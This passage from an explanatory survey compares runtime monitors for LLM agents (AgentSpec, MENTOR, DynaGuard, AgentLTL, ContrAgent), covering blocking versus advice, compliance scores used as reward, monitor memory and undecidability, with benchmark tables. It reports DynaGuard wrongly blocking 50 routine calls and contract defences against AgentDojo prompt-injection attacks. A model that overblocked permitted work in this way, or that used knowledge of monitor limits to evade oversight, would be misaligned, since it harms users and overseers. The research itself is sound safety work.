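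A language model also translates the written manual into rules. Another model writes test traces and labels them, and a program checks where the rules and labels disagree. The first model then either revises the rules or marks the label as wrong. Anand and colleagues stress that agreement between the rules and the labels doesn't prove that the rules are correct.

### Blocking without advice

Agents often get stuck when a monitor blocks a call without offering an alternative. In one MANTRA task, a user asks for a business-class seat on a short flight, but company rules allow only economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in five of those the agent never booked a flight. MENTOR suggested the same booking in economy.

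Explaining why a call was blocked isn't always enough either. The monitor DynaGuard uses a language model to judge calls and gives a reason when it blocks one. On an airline task, it blocked 50 calls in a row by Gemma, including simple lookups, because it wrongly treated every call as requiring the user's confirmation.

Across the four models in the table, average success was 46% without checks, 51% with AgentSpec and 65% with MENTOR's text advice. This is good evidence for MENTOR as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the advice. MENTOR also tracks unfinished duties, and it uses a language model to read free text, whereas AgentSpec had to rely on fixed keywords and patterns.

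### AgentLTL: one specification, three uses

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use one set of temporal rules for scoring, blocking and training. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a finished run is

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules / total weight of all rules)

AgentLTL gives an order rule a weight of 4, a rule about the number of calls a weight of 3, and a rule about exact arguments a weight of 1. With one rule of each kind, an agent that breaks only the order rule scores 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. The weights are a choice, and different ones could give the same run a different score.

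The benchmark has 12 procedures with loops, branches and lists, and each run requires 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools do simple arithmetic, and their names, such as tool_a, don't reveal the procedure. Elkoussy and Perez compared three settings. In the first, AgentLTL only scored finished runs. In "block and warn", it refused a forbidden call and explained why, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it. In "soft block", it ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

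| Model | Score only | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models, but the share of correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Ending runs was worse than warning for every model except Qwen3.5, probably because an agent can't correct a mistake after the run has ended. Ending a run can also do harm in real use. For example, if the monitor ends a run after the agent has cancelled an order but before it has issued the refund, the customer has neither the product nor the money.

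An agent can answer correctly even when it doesn't follow the required order of calls. Without blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on the full order of calls.

Elkoussy and Perez used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. The score made up half of the reward, the correctness of the answer a quarter, and similarity to a reference trace the other quarter. After training on 300 examples, the model answered 57.2% of the benchmark's tasks correctly, up from 13.4%, and its average compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775. It made 9 calls per task, down from 50.

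Correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% on two procedures left out of training. This suggests that the model learned more than fixed sequences, although there were only 39 tests. The compliance score was one of three parts of the reward, so it may not account for all of the improvement. The trained model still broke many rules (its compliance was 0.775), so the checks were still needed. Training took about 317 hours on a single machine.

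### Rules that need a later event

"Every refund has a later confirmation email" is a liveness property, like the rule about closing the ticket. The email may still come at any point during the run, so AgentLTL checks this kind of rule only at the end.

MENTOR gets around this by treating the end of the run as a call it can block. The rule then becomes "the agent doesn't stop before it has sent the email", which is a safety property. But blocking the end doesn't ensure that the agent will ever send the email. On MANTRA, MENTOR lets the agent stop after 25 calls even if duties remain, because a confused agent might otherwise never finish.

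Agent-C also checks whether the rules allow the run to end. If the agent still has an unmet obligation, Agent-C ends the run with an error. It guarantees that a completed run satisfies all the rules only if the run ends without this error.

A stricter rule can avoid the problem. If the email must be the agent's next action, a monitor can easily enforce the rule by blocking anything else. But this also forbids harmless steps, such as looking up the customer's address first.

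### How much a monitor has to remember

Some rules need the same small amount of memory however long the run lasts. Others require a list that keeps growing:

| Rule | What the monitor stores | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| every refund is at most 500 dollars | nothing | constant |
| a verification comes before any refund | one bit | constant |
| the agent issues at most two refunds | the number of refunds, up to three | constant |
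| all refunds together are at most 500 dollars | the running total | constant |
| a refund needs approval from the last 24 hours for the same order | recent approvals | grows with the number per day |
| refunds go only to verified customers | every verified customer | grows with the run |
| no card receives two refunds | every card refunded so far | grows with the run |

No implementation can avoid the growth in the last row. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cards, and any subset of them may already have received a refund. Any two different subsets differ by at least one card, and the next refund to that card should raise an alarm for only one of the subsets. If the monitor's memory were the same for both, it would respond the same way to both. It therefore needs a different memory state for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, which takes 1,000 bits. If the number of cards is unlimited, no fixed amount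 of memory is enough.

The monitor can sometimes look up the history instead of storing it. The shop's database already records which cards have received refunds, and Agent-C's read-only functions can query it. MonPoly, which reads only a log, has to build its own table. But Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data, which may not hold when several agents share a database.

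Agent-C also gives the solver the whole trace, so its formula grows with every call, even when one bit of state would be enough to check the rule. Z3 can reuse earlier work, which reduces the computation. MENTOR tracks its rules separately for each customer or route, so its memory use grows with the number of customers or routes.

### Contracts with counters

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe ContrAgent, a system in which the computation needed for each check doesn't depend on the length of the trace. Each contract has an assumption about what the environment must provide and a guarantee about what the agent must then do. For example, if the policy service supplies a valid refund limit, the agent must stay within it. If the limit is invalid, ContrAgent reports a fault in the environment, not the agent.

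ContrAgent keeps numbers such as the count of refunds in counters outside the automaton. At each event it updates the counters, checks whether conditions such as "at most two refunds" hold, and passes only the true or false results to the automaton. The automaton therefore stays finite even though the numbers have no upper limit. Unlike MonPoly's language, these contracts have no variables for "every customer" or "every card".

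Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks that the policy either permits or forbids. (Despite the similar name, this is not the benchmark with the scoring flaw.) The results are averages over seven domains with 40 tasks each:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| no policy | 91% | 32% | – |
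| policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

ContrAgent was almost as helpful as the agent without a policy and as safe as the language-model judge. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while putting the policy in the prompt blocked only 45%. But the weaker agent completed only 68% of the permitted tasks, because a monitor doesn't make an agent more capable.

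SOPBench's structured policies convert easily into contracts, so the benchmark is a favorable test for them. The contracts caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs recorded from 23 models. Xiao and colleagues attribute almost all the misses to requirements the contracts didn't cover.

They also mined contracts from recorded AgentDojo attacks. In a replay of runs by 22 models, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, and the mined ones reduced it to 1.7%. The mined contracts had an unfair advantage because the team tested them on the same attacks they were mined from. Even the other contracts used each task's reference solution, which a real agent doesn't have, to determine which recipients were legitimate.

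### When prediction becomes undecidable

A monitor can tell whether an agent has already broken a rule by checking its past actions, but predicting whether the agent can still satisfy all the rules is harder. Suppose every refund must be exactly 100 dollars, and the total must eventually equal 250 dollars. No sequence of refunds can satisfy both conditions, though each looks possible by itself. To find the conflict before the first refund, the monitor has to work out how the total changes from one step to the next.

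ContrAgent, by contrast, evaluates each condition using only the current event and its counters, so it would report the missing 250 dollars only at the end of the run. Xiao and colleagues also note that it may recognize a permanent violation later than the earliest possible moment, though it never reports one by mistake.

No algorithm can make such predictions for every set of rules. If rules can relate values at successive steps, they can describe a program that adds 1 to or subtracts 1from either of two counters and branches when a counter is zero. Such programs can simulate any other program. The rules can then require the run to end only when the simulated program halts, so a permitted continuation exists only if it does. Deciding whether any given program halts is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

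Prediction remains decidable for more limited kinds of rules:

- rules that compare each event's values only with fixed limits, such as "every refund is at most 500 dollars";
- rules that also check whether a value is larger than, smaller than or equal to the one at the previous step, but do no arithmetic with them;
- rules about values with finitely many possibilities, such as a total in whole dollars that can't exceed 500.

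Agent-C's language allows addition and multiplication of whole numbers in formulas about all points in time. No algorithm can decide every such formula, so Z3 may reach Agent-C's time limit without an answer, and Agent-C may then discard a harmless call. A rule that concerns only the past, like the shop's identity rule, requires no prediction, because if the trace satisfies the rule so far, the agent can stop there without breaking it.
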